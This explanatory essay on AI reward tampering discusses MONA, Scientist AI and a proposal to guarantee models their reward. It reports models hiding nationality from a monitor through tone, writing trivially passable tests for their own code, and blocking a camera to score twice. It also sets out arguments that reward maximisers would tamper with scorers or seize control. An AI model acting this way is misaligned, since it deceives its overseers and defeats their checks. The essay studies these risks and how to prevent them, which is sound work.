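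A system with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Suppose a planner is rewarded for clean, cheap water, and the cheapest purifier sedates people. The planner has no reason to avoid that purifier, because effects on mood don't count toward its reward. An impact penalty would at least count the sedation as a change.

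### Rewarding the forecast instead of the result

Drugging a country would take many steps, and the reward would come only when the survey office collected its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the earlier steps credit for that result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method from Google DeepMind that withholds this credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each state s, the system learns to choose the action a that maximises

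r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. An ordinary agent maximises the immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect afterwards.

Suppose the first step is to order a chemical for the waterworks. Ordering a sedative eventually leads to a score of 9.5, and ordering chlorine leads to 7.4, so ordinary training reinforces ordering the sedative. Under MONA, an overseer who had never heard of the sedative might rate that order 0.2 for usefulness and the chlorine order 0.6, and the later survey wouldn't change either rating. The system gets no extra credit for an order whose purpose she can't see, so she doesn't have to detect a plot. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that the system has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, but not later ones.

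The researchers tested MONA on loan applications with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to grant the loan. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

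With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more doubt. The monitor almost never objected, and the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its accuracy.

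The experiment is weaker evidence about how models learn concealment from monitoring. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used the hidden method. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In a coding task where the model wrote the tests for its own program, ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers had kept back. A third experiment used a grid in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice for a task it was supposed to do once. The fully myopic agent didn't block the camera, but agents that planned over more steps learned to do so.

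These results depend on the approval being a real forecast. When the researchers instead let a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hidden signals came back. A government that based its approval on a simulated happiness survey would again give the system a reason to drug people.

A system trained with MONA also misses good plans that no overseer would understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and repair those systems' faults.

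MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step. If the drugging plan fits into one contract for "water treatment", the system gains by making the contract sound attractive to the overseer. Flattery also works within one step, so MONA would not have stopped a chatbot from learning it through thumbs-up clicks. The designers can divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and have her rate each step before it takes effect, so that she isn't drugged when she rates it. But a more persuasive system would need smaller steps, and nobody knows how small they would have to be.

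### Building a system without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would rather not build a powerful reward maximiser at all. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish out of the trainer's hands once it has grown into a grizzly. An AI's reward is a number stored in a computer, which is part of the world the AI can act on. They cite a 2022 proof by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best policy for a maximiser of long-term reward is to take control of that number and protect its control.

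If this is right, drugging people is only the second-best plan, because it earns 9.5 points a month and writing to the memory earns 10. People would then matter to the machine mainly because they could switch it off. Suppose it can either improve public services for ten years, for 888 points, or tamper at once, for 1,200 points if it succeeds and none if it fails. Tampering has the higher expected score if its chance of success is above 74 per cent. Until its chance is that high, the machine scores better by behaving well, like the machine in Bostrom's story of the project sponsor.

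However, the argument applies to a system whose goal is future reward, and training on rewards may not produce such a system. Bengio and colleagues call tampering the correct way to generalise from training. But until a system can tamper, it earns the same reward whether its goal is to please the trainers or to fill the memory location, so the training data fit either goal. And an agent that judged the future by its current scoring rule would have no reason to overwrite the number.

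Their alternative, *Scientist AI*, has two parts. One develops theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training objective would not depend on anything it caused, so it would not be rewarded for making people happier or easier to predict. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, it could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on events.

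Such a system would treat people's answers as evidence about their lives. If it knew that the water contained a sedative, it would learn something about the sedative from a sudden run of tens, but very little about public services. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

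One objection is that people would put the goals back. If an official asks which policy would raise reported happiness most, an honest answer might be to drug people, and another system could then do it. Scientist AI would need a definition of harm to serve as a guardrail, and a planner could search for the guardrail's mistakes as it could with any other judge. The paper sets out a research plan and accepts that agency could emerge unintentionally, so the design would have to prevent it. Companies also want agents that can act, so they may choose those over a system that only answers questions.

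### Giving the system its reward

Some models may come to seek reward, and one 2026 proposal is to give it to them. Developers would guarantee a high reward for every task, unless they caught the model behaving dangerously, and add a small bonus for good work. The proposal is justified by analogy with feeding hungry people who might otherwise steal food, which is cheaper than guarding every shop.

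Suppose a model would normally get a reward of 0.5 for honest work on a hard task. If it tampers with the scorer, it has a 90% chance of getting 1 and a 10% chance of being caught and getting nothing. Tampering then has an expected reward of 0.9, so a model that acts only to maximize expected reward will tamper. If the developers guarantee 0.95 for any honest attempt, honest work has the higher expected reward.

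This would work for a happiness planner only if it wanted a high number in its memory. The developers could then write in a 10 every month, and it would have no reason to drug anyone. If it wanted people to *answer* 10, they could not satisfy it this easily. They would have to find out which it wanted, perhaps by offering it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. In an informal trial that accompanied the proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having any such preferences, which could be true or just what it had learned to say.

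A model that is sure of its reward may also stop trying. The developers could train it to put in more effort, but this might make it harder to satisfy. A more serious danger is that the model wants more than reward. If it is motivated mostly by reward and partly by a hidden ambition for power, satisfying its desire for reward could leave that ambition to direct its behavior. The model also has to believe the promise of reward, although it knows that its developers can deceive it and change its beliefs. Even a model that wanted only reward would have a reason to seize control once it was more confident of succeeding than of the developers keeping their promise.
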